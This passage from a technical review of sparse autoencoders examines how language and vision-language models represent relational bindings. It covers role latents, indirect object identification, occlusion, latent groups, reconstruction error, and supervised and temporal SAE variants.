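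The linear probes that Zhang and McCoy built from the same tensor products are better evidence. A constructed probe's score for "actor" as the subject is essentially the value of the "subject-actor" latent before the ReLU, so the probe's accuracy measures how often the correct latent is the most active of the 77 for that slot. For subjects, this was 100% in EmbeddingGemma and 89.6% in ModernBERT. Latents that responded equally to subjects and objects would be right only about half the time. The constructed latents therefore do separate roles, but in ModernBERT the wrong subject latent is the most active in about one sentence in ten, despite an average quality of 99.8%.

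### Echoes and the missing second clause

If an SAE has one latent for "actor" as subject and another for "actor" as object, they may be echo features, which are latents that represent the same concept in different roles. In the constructed SAE they are echoes by design, because they share the vector $f_\star$ and differ only in the unbinding vector. In a trained SAE, the two latents could instead be unrelated directions that happen to involve the same word.

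Zhang and McCoy found evidence that the embedding models themselves have a common rule for combining nouns with roles. They withheld seven nouns from the subject slot and seven others from the object slot, fitted the tensor product to the remaining sentences, and tested it on sentences with the withheld combinations. The variance explained fell only from 97.3% to 95.1% on average. A noun's vector as subject is therefore largely predictable from the same noun as object and from other nouns as subjects.

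They did not look for this rule in the top-k dictionaries. Someone could fit one matrix that maps subject latents to object latents for some occupations, then test it on the rest.

Role latents distinguish "the linguist will see the student" from "the student will see the linguist". Each of these sentences has only one subject and one object, so the role latents are enough to tell who sees whom. They may not be enough for a longer text, such as "The linguist will see the student. The actor will see the chef." If the vector at the second full stop represents both sentences, the latents for the linguist and the actor as subjects and the student and the chef as objects all fire there. The same four would fire if the linguist saw the chef and the actor saw the student. This is the Alice and Bob problem again, and solving it would take narrower roles, such as "subject of the first sentence", or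 a separate vector for each sentence.

The editing criterion is also largely untested. Zhang and McCoy tested the directions that an edit to SAE latents would use, but did not edit the latents. They took an activation from one prompt, replaced the fitted contribution of its subject with that of another subject, and used the result in place of the second prompt's real activation. Across layers and tokens, the effects correlated with those of ordinary activation patching at 0.9998 or above in all three language models. So changing only the subject's part of the vector had nearly the same effect as using the whole activation from the other prompt.

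### Names and positions in GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to treat two names differently. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that in the smallest GPT-2 model, some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where it first appeared, and later heads use this information to avoid that name and copy the other one.

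Three attributes describe each prompt: the name that occurs once, the name that repeats, and which of the two comes first. Together they determine which name is in which position, so a dictionary with a latent for each attribute value would satisfy the joint-reading criterion.

The researchers first built such a dictionary with labels, as a benchmark for SAEs. It approximates the activation $a(p)$ of an attention head on prompt $p$ as a mean plus one vector for each attribute:

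$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{once}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}, \qquad u_{\text{once}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{once}=\text{Mary}] - \bar a$$

This has the same additive form as the address in the toy transformer, with three parts instead of two. Putting these reconstructions into the model preserved its ability to do the task, and keeping only the reconstruction error destroyed it. SAEs trained on task prompts also did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on ordinary web text did not.

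The second test measures control. To change Mary to another name, a search procedure removes one active latent and adds one from the activation of the prompt altered to use that name. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same word as it does with the altered prompt's real activation. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed latent accounted for. This matters because an SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of the three attributes. Swapping one of those latents would change the name, but it would also overwrite the other two attributes.

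SAEs with an ordinary L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs (a newer design) and especially top-k SAEs were competitive with it. A preprint by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had concluded that SAEs fell short of supervised features, but that conclusion depended on the type of SAE.

The good result came under favorable conditions. The researchers set $k$ to 3 to match the number of attributes, which is usually unknown. The search could also use the target activation to choose different latents for every edit. When the researchers instead chose latents by their F1 scores for the names or positions involved, the SAEs were less competitive, so the latents that best detected an attribute were not always the best for changing it.

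Training data also mattered. In a second task, a short story says that a child loves an animal and a sport, such as cats and football, and ends with "loved both". The researchers tested a small model trained on children's stories, using top-k SAEs trained on the same kind of stories. A supervised edit could change the animal without changing the sport, but swapping two, four, six or eight SAE latents did not reproduce the edit's full effect. As with Alice's city, these facts come from the prompt, but the story has only one child, so the task doesn't require the model to track who loves what.

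In the third test, many latents had an F1 above 0.8 for some description in terms of the three attributes. The allowed descriptions included single values, combinations of attributes and sets of several names, so a high score doesn't mean that a latent represents one name. Precision can also be as low as 0.67 at an F1 of 0.8, so up to a third of such a latent's firings could be errors.

### When one name hides another

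The most serious failure for bindings occurred in one attention head in layer 10. Its query vector represents both names, and removing either one changes the model's preference between them by a similar amount, but the SAEs found latents almost exclusively for the name that occurs once. With the best settings, 85% of names had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 when they occurred once, compared with 10% when they were repeated. Increasing the dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 latents raised the share for repeated names only from 5% to 10%.

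Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion and attribute it partly to the vectors for the non-repeated name being slightly longer. As they subtracted more of those vectors from the activations, the SAEs found steadily more latents for the repeated name.

The L1 penalty could magnify such a difference. With the loss $\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$, a latent for a separate feature of strength $a > \lambda/2$ lowers the loss by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$ each time the feature occurs. At $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.25 for a feature of strength 1 and 0.16 for one of strength 0.9, so a 10% weaker feature gives a 36% smaller reduction.

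An SAE could miss half of a binding in the same way. If a model represents Alice slightly more strongly than Paris in the same vector, the SAE might have a clean latent for Alice and none for Paris. The reconstruction could still look good because most of the variance comes from Alice's representation.

The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small subset of the prompts with the same order, and the subsets had no clear meaning. The split latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than expected by chance, so random variation in training doesn't fully explain them.

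A toy model suggests that the SAE objective can favor splitting one variable across many latents. Its activations come from two round clusters of points, which an ideal dictionary would describe with two latents. An SAE with many randomly placed latents could have a lower loss than the ideal one, even with unlimited training data, because the extra latents help to reconstruct the random scatter within each cluster. If the order of the names were split this way, a researcher who wanted to read or change it would have to find and combine all of the fragments.

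### Groups of latents for countries and capitals

One response to splitting is to work with groups of latents. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used existing SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents each. For each prompt, they selected the five most active latents at each token and linked latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then discarded latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups often corresponded to a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city".

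Removing a group had a predictable effect. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China group, its top answers were Madrid and Warsaw, both capitals of other countries. Without the capital group, the probability of "Beijing" fell to 6%, and the most likely words included "China".

Deng and colleagues then removed one group while amplifying another. For a question about China's language, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group changed the top answer to "English", and replacing the "language" group with the "capital" group changed it to "Beijing". The table shows how often such edits produced the intended answer.

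| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| translation of a word | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| transformation of a verb, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, changing both parts worked about as often as it would if the two edits failed independently ($0.96 \times 0.93 \approx 0.89$), as expected if the country and relation groups combine freely. For translation, changing both parts worked 64% of the time, while the same calculation predicts 73%, so those groups interfered with each other somewhat more. In the verb task, edits that had to change the relation almost never worked when the target was a synonym, an antonym or a past tense.

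For country facts, editing only the most influential latent for each concept and relation succeeded in 83%, 83% and 75% of cases, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for editing groups of latents. Deng and colleagues conclude that a concept is distributed over many latents. The groups also span many layers. The China group starts in the first layer and extends through nearly all of them, so after an edit to one latent, the model can still recover the answer from information about China in other layers.

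The comparison has two weaknesses. Groups change more of the activation than single latents do, and the researchers did not compare these groups with others of the same size. The researchers also chose each single latent by how much removing it disturbed the output, which may not find the best one to amplify. A fairer baseline would use one well-chosen China latent in every layer.

The success rates also depend on human judgment. The researchers selected groups by the effect of removing them, merged several in the translation and verb tasks, and tuned the strength of the edits. Automatic descriptions of the latents were a poor guide. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents described as about Scotland.

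Most groups were fairly specific. Removing those for a country and a relation left accuracy at 100% on the other country questions and 93% on translation. Removing verb groups did more damage, lowering accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

All of this concerns knowledge stored in the model's weights. The question about China mentions neither Beijing nor Abuja, so the groups for China and "capital" specify which fact to retrieve, and the weights supply the answer. The weights also link Nigeria to Abuja, so the edits can work perfectly even if no latent or group represents that link. The edits therefore show little about whether an SAE can recover a link given in a prompt, such as that Alice lives in Paris.

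A small change to the prompt would test the groups on facts given in context. The prompt could state made-up capitals for both countries, such as Lima for China and Oslo for Nigeria, and then ask for China's. If replacing the China group with the Nigeria group produced "Oslo", the groups would also control retrieval from the prompt. If it produced "Abuja", they would mainly control stored knowledge.

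### A spatial relation without a latent of its own

In images, the relation between two objects can be changed while the objects stay the same. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, made 355 pairs of construction-site images, each image showing one worker and one excavator. The images in a pair differ only in whether the worker stands close to the excavator or well away from it, so a latent for workers or for excavators can't be used to distinguish them.

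Zhou trained top-k SAEs on activations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and searched for the single latent that best tracked each object and the one that best tracked the relation. The scores in the table are areas under the ROC curve, the same ranking probability as Zhang and McCoy's quality score, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Variable | Where in the model | Best single latent | Linear probe |
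|---|---|---|---|
| worker present | link between vision and language parts | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| excavator present | vision layer 27 | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| worker near or far | language layer 21 | 0.548 | 0.824 |

The latents for objects retain about two thirds of the probe's advantage over guessing, while the latent for the relation retains about 15%. The relation latent also separates near from far less well than the model's own answers about whether the worker is in danger, which score 0.681. Zhou concludes that many units together carry the relation and that no identifiable latent does.

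Another possible explanation is the SAE's training data. Of the 50,000 training images, 37,003 were from a general photo collection, and only 723 of the construction photos had labels for both a worker and an excavator. A latent for the distance between the two would very rarely have reduced the training loss. An SAE trained on many more scenes with both might learn one.

The probe scored 0.521, close to chance, on 140 unedited photographs labeled by people for whether a worker was inside the excavator's operating area. It may have learned something specific to the edited images, such as the position of a single pasted figure, rather than a general relation of nearness. If so, the lack of a matching latent would be less surprising.

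The comparison also sets a single latent against a probe that uses the whole activation. A probe restricted to five or ten latents would show whether a small group carries the relation, as the groups found by Deng and colleagues do for countries. The SAE at this layer leaves about a fifth or a sixth of the variance unexplained, so its latents might not contain the relation. Running the original probe separately on the reconstruction and on the error would show which of them carries it.

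## Binding information in the reconstruction error

Zhou's search for a latent that separates near from far could have failed in two ways. The SAE may have left the relation out of its reconstruction, or it may have rebuilt the relation from many latents, none of which tracks it well. Researchers use the term "dark matter" for both. To separate them, write an activation as its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error:

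$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

If a binding is only in $e$, the SAE has omitted it, and studying the latents will not find it. If the binding is in $\hat{x}$ but no small group of latents carries it, it is scattered, and a researcher may still recover it by combining many latents. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for the variance that an SAE fails to explain, which is only in $e$. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term for relational information that a search for meaningful features would miss, which includes scattered bindings too.

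*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports that the reconstructions preserve the toy transformer's full task accuracy, although the additive addresses lack clean latents. The addresses are therefore scattered across latents. The error may still contain a trace of them, because the correct fact normally outscores the others by so much that the reconstruction could weaken an address considerably without changing any answer. Comparing that margin before and after substituting the reconstruction for the original activations would show whether the addresses are weakened.

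### How little variance a binding needs

*Investigating Relational Composition* reports that the toy model's SAEs explain almost all of the variance, but this alone would not show that the reconstructions preserve the addresses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives an extreme example of how high explained variance can hide errors. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. As a result, a single direction can account for most of the variance in the residual stream. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well explains most of the variance even if it reconstructs the rest badly.

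If $w_1$ is the share of variance along that direction, and the SAE reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the other variance}}{\text{unexplained share of all variance}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B this ratio is about 890, and the variance outside the main direction is only about 0.11% of the total. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A binding marker could therefore make up a third of the variance outside the main direction, and an SAE could omit it completely and still explain 99.96% of the total.

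The problem is milder in most cases. Delisle and Tan used fairly small SAEs, with four times as many latents as dimensions. In Gemma Scope 2, a published collection of SAEs, the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction is about 2.1 times the overall share, and normalizing the activations substantially reduces the problem in other published SAEs. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this cut the error on the remaining variance by 33.9%, but about 22% of that variance was still unexplained. In the other models they tested, the error fell by less than 5%.

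A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an ordinary SAE that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activation along that direction with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE trained partly to preserve the model's predictions used two latents for the same cluster. A binding could be the reverse case, with little variance but a large effect on the answer.

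Good reconstruction doesn't rule out scattering either. In a synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but its latents closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features. When some features were more common than others, even the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of them, and almost all of those were among the most common. Features for particular entity–attribute pairs would usually be rare.

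### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error is a linear function of the original activation. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from $x$, leaving out the constant term here, and split the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

If an SAE omits a binding marker, the marker should appear in the linear part of the reconstruction error. Suppose $x = v_{\text{Paris}} + b_1$, where $b_1$ marks the first pair, and the SAE has a latent for Paris but none for any marker. The error is then $b_1$. If the markers are perpendicular to the city vectors, projecting $x$ onto the marker subspace, which is a linear operation, gives this error exactly. Nonlinear error is more likely to come from the SAE's mistakes, such as a latent that fires when it should be off, because whether a latent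 fires depends on a threshold.

The researchers used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the regressions on 150,000 activations from ordinary text and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of $x$ explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. SAEs of different sizes also tended to have large errors on the same tokens.

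At a fixed sparsity, the linear part of the error shrinks as the SAE gets wider, while the nonlinear part stays roughly constant in the middle layers the researchers examined. In other layers the nonlinear part seems to shrink somewhat, though fewer SAEs were available there. Allowing more active latents per token also reduces the nonlinear part. If the trend in the middle layers continues, even very wide SAEs will leave some of both kinds of error. A wider dictionary could therefore pick up an omitted marker, but is not guaranteed to.

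Engels and colleagues suggest that linear error consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned, plus a dense component that a sparse dictionary can't represent. They support this with synthetic data made from an SAE's own reconstructions, where they could control the missing latents and the added noise. Their method estimated the sources of error well on this data but failed on sums of random vectors. The method is therefore a reasonable way to look for missing features, but linear error does not directly measure how many there are.

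Training new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error modestly supported the distinction between them. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better encoder reduced the total error slightly but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts matter to the model.

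Later work shows that the linear part of the error also depends on the training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones, and their remaining error was smaller and less linear. A general dictionary apparently lacked room for many medical features that a specialized one could learn. Training on text with many entity–attribute pairs might similarly recover omitted binding markers, although the medical study did not test relations.

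The massive activations that Delisle and Tan describe are unlikely to explain all of these results, because Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out just the first token lowers the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. The same step would not have worked for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%.

### Features with more than one dimension

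Some information may not fit a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which Engels and others found that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles in two-dimensional subspaces. Changing the activation within those subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the models use the circles. Researchers still dispute whether a circle is one two-dimensional feature, because correlated one-dimensional features can produce the same shape when a layer compresses them.

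Binding markers could have this form. Suppose the marker on a person is a point on a circle at angle $\theta_1$, and the marker on a city is a point at angle $\theta_2$. The model can test whether they match with an inner product:

$$\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2) = \cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2 + \sin\theta_1\sin\theta_2$$

The comparison needs both coordinates, because a latent that gives only $\cos\theta$ has the same value for markers at 60 and $-60$ degrees and would make two different pairs look the same. Feng and Steinhardt found that many linear combinations of markers also work as markers. This is compatible with a continuous space like this one, but it does not show that the space is circular.

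A multi-dimensional marker may be left in the error, but an SAE can also reconstruct most or all of it, spread over several latents whose labels may not reveal that they belong together. For example, four latents, one at each end of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct any point on a circle exactly with at most two active at a time. With seven evenly spaced latents and only one active at a time, the average error is about 6% of the squared length. The survey also mentions a curved representation in a counting task that SAE latents divide into separate pieces.

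In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that it can be useful to describe related features as one multidimensional feature when they act as coordinates. The grid of entity and relation numbers that Dai and colleagues found might be an example, although two ordinary graded latents could also represent it.

### What a fixed error term hides

Researchers also use SAEs to build sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of how latents in one layer affect latents in later layers and the final answer. Because the reconstructions are imperfect, the graph usually includes an error node for each SAE, which represents everything in $e$. O'Neill and colleagues credit this approach to Marks and others. Engels and colleagues describe the error terms in current circuit analysis as large enough to complicate interpretation.

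Subject–verb agreement shows why this matters for relations. In "The keys to the cabinet are old" and "The key to the cabinets is old", one noun is singular and the other plural. To predict the right verb, the model must represent which number belongs to the subject. If the SAE has latents for "singular noun" and "plural noun" but leaves the link to the subject in $e$, both latents are active in both sentences, so they can't determine the verb.

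A circuit analysis that keeps $e$ fixed would not reveal this problem. Before any edit, $\hat{x} + e$ equals $x$, so the model makes its usual predictions whatever the latents represent. If a researcher then removes every latent outside the proposed circuit but leaves $e$ in place, the model may still choose the right verb because $e$ supplies the missing binding information. The circuit would seem to explain agreement even though its latents only detect singular and plural nouns.

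A simple check is to replace $e$ with its average over sentences with singular and plural subjects. If accuracy then falls to chance, the circuit depended on information in the error. The attribution score of an error node gives a rough estimate of the same dependence. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is", and let $x'$ and $e'$ come from the other sentence. For small changes,

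$$m(x') - m(x) \approx \nabla m \cdot (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) + \nabla m \cdot (e' - e)$$

The second term is the error's contribution. A large value shows that the error affects the choice of verb, but it does not show what information the error contains.

The size of the reconstruction error is a poor substitute for this measurement. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B and measured how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect. On subject–verb agreement, the unexplained variance had a correlation of only $-0.11$ with how often the predicted effect had the wrong sign, compared with 0.43 for the paper's own measure of how well the effects combine. The test did not replace the error, so it does not show how much subject–verb agreement depends on $e$.

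Replacing the error can also damage the model in ways unrelated to agreement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem with circuits made of attention heads and perceptron layers. With one way of selecting the circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. They report preliminary evidence of the same problem in circuits made of learned features. Experiments that replace the error should therefore include a control task that uses the same words but does not depend on which noun is the subject.

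### Testing where a binding lies

Such a test can also place an entity–attribute binding. Take the prompts "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." and "Alice lives in London. Bob lives in Paris." Let $x$ and $x'$ be their activations at the final full stop, and let $m$ now be the model's preference for Paris over London when asked about Alice. If copying $x'$ into the first prompt changes the answer, the next step is to copy the reconstruction and the error separately:

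$$r = \frac{m(\hat{x} + e) - m(\hat{x}' + e)}{m(x) - m(x')}, \qquad q = \frac{m(\hat{x} + e) - m(\hat{x} + e')}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the effect that comes from the reconstruction, and $q$ is the share that comes from the error. If later layers respond linearly, the shares add up to 1. A value of $r$ near 1 means the binding is in the reconstruction. The researcher can then swap a few latents at a time to find out whether the binding is clean or scattered.

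Binding IDs need a different version of the test because the markers are on separate tokens. The researcher can swap activations between the "Paris" and "London" tokens in the same prompt. The table shows the expected answer about Alice, assuming that the reconstruction contains the cities themselves and that, as Feng and Steinhardt found, token position doesn't matter.

| What the tokens exchange | If the markers are in the reconstruction | If the markers are in the error |
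|---|---|---|
| whole activations | Paris | Paris |
| reconstructions only | Paris | London |
| errors only | Paris | London |

In the right-hand column, each partial exchange separates the cities from their markers, so Alice's marker now matches London.

Probes on $\hat{x}$ and $e$ are a useful first step, but they can overstate how much of the binding is in the error. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations. If an SAE reproduced a binding marker at 90% of its strength, the error would contain the other 10%, and a probe could amplify that remainder and read the binding perfectly. Patching would attribute only about 10% of the effect to the error. Patching also needs a control, because combining a reconstruction from one prompt with an error from another may produce an unnatural activation. Taking the error from a different prompt with the same pairing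 would measure the damage from mixing alone.

Makelov and colleagues ran the closest test on a pretrained model, using indirect object identification. Their SAEs trained on task prompts did well, so those reconstructions largely preserved the information about which name repeats. The SAEs trained on general text did worse, but they had also received less tuning, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes. Engels and colleagues added parts of the error back in larger models, but measured only general text prediction. Neither study swapped reconstructions or errors between prompts that give the same entities different attributes, so their results do not show whether SAEs omit such bindings or scatter them in pretrained models.

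## Methods that build relational structure into the decomposition

A standard SAE has no component specifically for relations, so the data and the sparsity penalty determine whether it represents a binding in a readable form. Several newer methods build in an assumption about relations, using labels, earlier tokens, attention scores or products of latents.

### One latent per relation

*AlignSAE* assumes that the researcher already knows which relations matter. The main experiments use GPT-2, fine-tuned on synthetic biographies of 1,000 people, and ask about six relations, such as birth city, employer and university. The SAE has 10,000 ordinary latents and six reserved ones, called slots, one for each relation. Training begins without labels, on reconstruction and sparsity alone, and then adds three losses:

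$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{slot}}),\, \text{relation}\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \lVert \mathrm{corr}(z_{\text{slot}}, z_{\text{free}}) \rVert_F^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(V(z_{\text{slot}})),\, \text{answer}\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the correct option gets a high probability. The alignment loss makes the correct slot the most active one. The decorrelation loss $\mathcal{L}_\perp$ discourages the ordinary latents from duplicating the slots. For the value loss, a small extra network $V$ predicts the answer from the slots alone.

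At layer 6, the most active slot matched the relation on all test questions, and on 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. To test whether a slot controls GPT-2's answer, the researchers added its decoder direction to the residual stream. If the question asks for someone's birth date, adding the "university" direction should make GPT-2 name that person's university. This worked in 54% of cases at a strength of 1, 84.7% at a strength of 2 and 23% at a strength of 10. The abstract gives 94.8% instead of the 84.7% in the main results.

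The table shows what happened when the researchers left out one loss at a time, using the best strength for each version.

| Losses | Relation identified, unfamiliar wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 91% | 85% |
| no alignment loss | 17% | 5% |
| no decorrelation loss | 69% | 5% |
| no value loss | 17% | 72% |

Guessing would identify the relation 17% of the time. Without the decorrelation loss, the slots were still fairly good detectors but almost useless for control, which the researchers attribute to information leaking into the ordinary latents. Without the value loss, the slots identified the relation no better than guessing, yet swaps often worked, though at a strength of 100.

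The researchers chose the relations and trained a latent for each, and the loss rewards a clean match, so the slots do not show that GPT-2 itself has one direction per relation. They acknowledge that the result shows only that the information is linearly accessible, which a linear probe would also show. Labels also define the latents in the SAEs that Zhang and McCoy constructed from tensor products. A method that discovers relations would have to find "birth city" without being given that label.

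*AlignSAE* also reports that a standard SAE spreads each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents, while the supervised SAE uses about one slot. This comparison favors the slots because the measure weights latents by their average activation on questions about a relation, so it includes latents that fire equally for every relation. For the supervised SAE, the published formula covers only the six slots, so the result can't exceed six.

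A bigger problem for bindings is that a relation slot identifies the relation but not the entity. The "university" slot should fire for a question about anyone's university. When a swap succeeds, GPT-2 names the right person's university because the rest of its activations still identify the person and its weights store the fact. When swaps failed at a strength of 2, 75% of the wrong answers were still of the right type. In one failure at a strength of 10, the swap changed a question from university to major, and GPT-2 answered "Geography" when that person's major was physical therapy.

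In one reported run, the value loss was still 3.41 after training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for the correct answer. The slots in that run were mostly not enough to determine the answer, although the researchers describe the value loss as a guarantee that the slots are sufficient to predict it.

Joint reading would require latents for people as well as relations, which the same supervised training could in principle provide. The conjunctive criterion would require 6,000 slots, one for each person's value of each relation.

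A harder task used 20 relations and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model had to name the mentor and then the classmate. The correct slot was always the most active at both steps. Swaps succeeded about four times as often as with a standard SAE, and more often than with directions from a linear probe that classified the relations almost perfectly. Because the model uses the two relations at different tokens, the slots don't need to encode which comes first. A stricter test would use a single vector containing both relations.

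### Predicting a token from its context

*Priors in Time* argues that the SAE objective itself is a poor match for language. Minimising reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, summed over tokens, is equivalent to finding the most probable latents under a prior that multiplies over tokens:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the sparsity penalty. Under this prior, latents at different tokens are independent of each other, and the expected number of active latents is the same throughout the text. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B fit neither assumption. Their dimension grows as the text gets longer, and activations at earlier tokens account for up to 80% of the variance at the current one.

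The independence assumption is a prior, however, so a standard SAE can still have a latent that fires at ten tokens in a row if the same direction is present at all ten. The assumption means only that the SAE can't use earlier tokens to infer that the direction is still there, and that the full sparsity penalty applies at each token.

The proposed alternative, called a Temporal SAE, splits the code for each token into a part that context predicts and a part that is new:

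$$\hat{x}_t = D\big(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}}\big), \qquad z_t^{\text{new}} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_t^{\text{pred}})\big)$$

$D$ is the dictionary and $\sigma$ is an ordinary sparse activation function such as TopK. An attention layer computes the predictable code from earlier tokens, which it weights using the current token. Only the new code has to be sparse.

On Gemma-2-2B, this method reconstructed activations about as well as a standard BatchTopK SAE. It explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for the SAE. The predictable part made up about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's size but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance by itself, while the new part explained 64% to 66%. Some of the predictable part may just be an offset shared by all tokens, since a component that hardly varies adds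 size without explaining variance.

Still, the predictable code follows slow changes in a text. Its similarity to the slowly varying half of the activations was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37, so they also captured some of the slow part, though much less.

Another test is closer to binding. In "The old man the boat", readers tend to take "old man" as a noun phrase, although "man" is the verb. The predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading one. This is evidence that the predictable codes capture which words belong together, but the test compares whole codes, so it does not show which latents carry the relation.

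The other test used a relation that existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned ordinary words such as "apple" and "car" to the points of a small graph and gave Gemma a random walk of 500 steps along its links. The graph's shape was clearly visible in the two main directions of the predictable code, but only partly visible in standard SAE codes. The researchers then edited the last token's code to match another point on the graph. For four of the nine points, the model's predictions changed to the neighbours of the new point. No edit to the other codes achieved this. This is encouraging for the editing criterion, but the edit changed many latents at once and failed for five of the nine points.

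The method may still not recover who lives where, because it builds the predictable code from a weighted average of information at earlier tokens. An average over "Alice", "Paris", "Bob" and "London" doesn't preserve which person goes with which city, unless the codes already contain binding markers or the weights favor one pair. If the codes do contain markers, the part of Paris's marker that Alice's token predicts would end up in the predictable code. That code is dense, and the researchers tried to label individual latents only in the new code. The method might therefore help locate a binding without providing latents that a person can read.

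### Decomposing the match between tokens

Attention already compares tokens, which an SAE applied to one token at a time can't do. If sparse dictionaries describe the tokens behind a head's query $W_Q x_q$ and key $W_K x_k$, with directions $d_i$ and $e_j$ and activations $a_i$ and $b_j$, the attention score is approximately

$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j M_{ij}, \qquad M_{ij} = d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_j$$

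leaving out constant terms and the usual scaling. Each $M_{ij}$ says how much a particular query latent and key latent together contribute to the score.

A bilinear sparse dictionary learns its query and key latents by training to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the vectors themselves. This avoids using latents for differences that barely affect attention, such as whether an irrelevant token's score is very low or extremely low. A mask then removes most pairs of latents, leaving those that matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier method that learns such a sparse mask.

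Such a mask could show how a model matches addresses. In the toy transformer with additive addresses, an ideal mask would keep 110 pairs, matching each of the 100 entities and 10 relations with itself. With a dictionary of conjunctive latents, it would need 1,000 pairs. But as with an ordinary SAE, the dictionary could learn conjunctive latents even if the model's addresses are additive. The pairs must also be specific. A pair that links "a name should come next" to "this is a name" helps explain why a head attends to names, but not why it chooses Alice over Bob.

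Lee and colleagues take a different approach that requires no dictionary. The researcher chooses a property and collects keys that match the query on that property ($k^+$) and keys that do not ($k^-$), keeping everything else the same on average. The method then computes

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

Contributions that are equal in both cases cancel. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that carry the chosen property, one set for queries and one for keys. The number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the property occupies.

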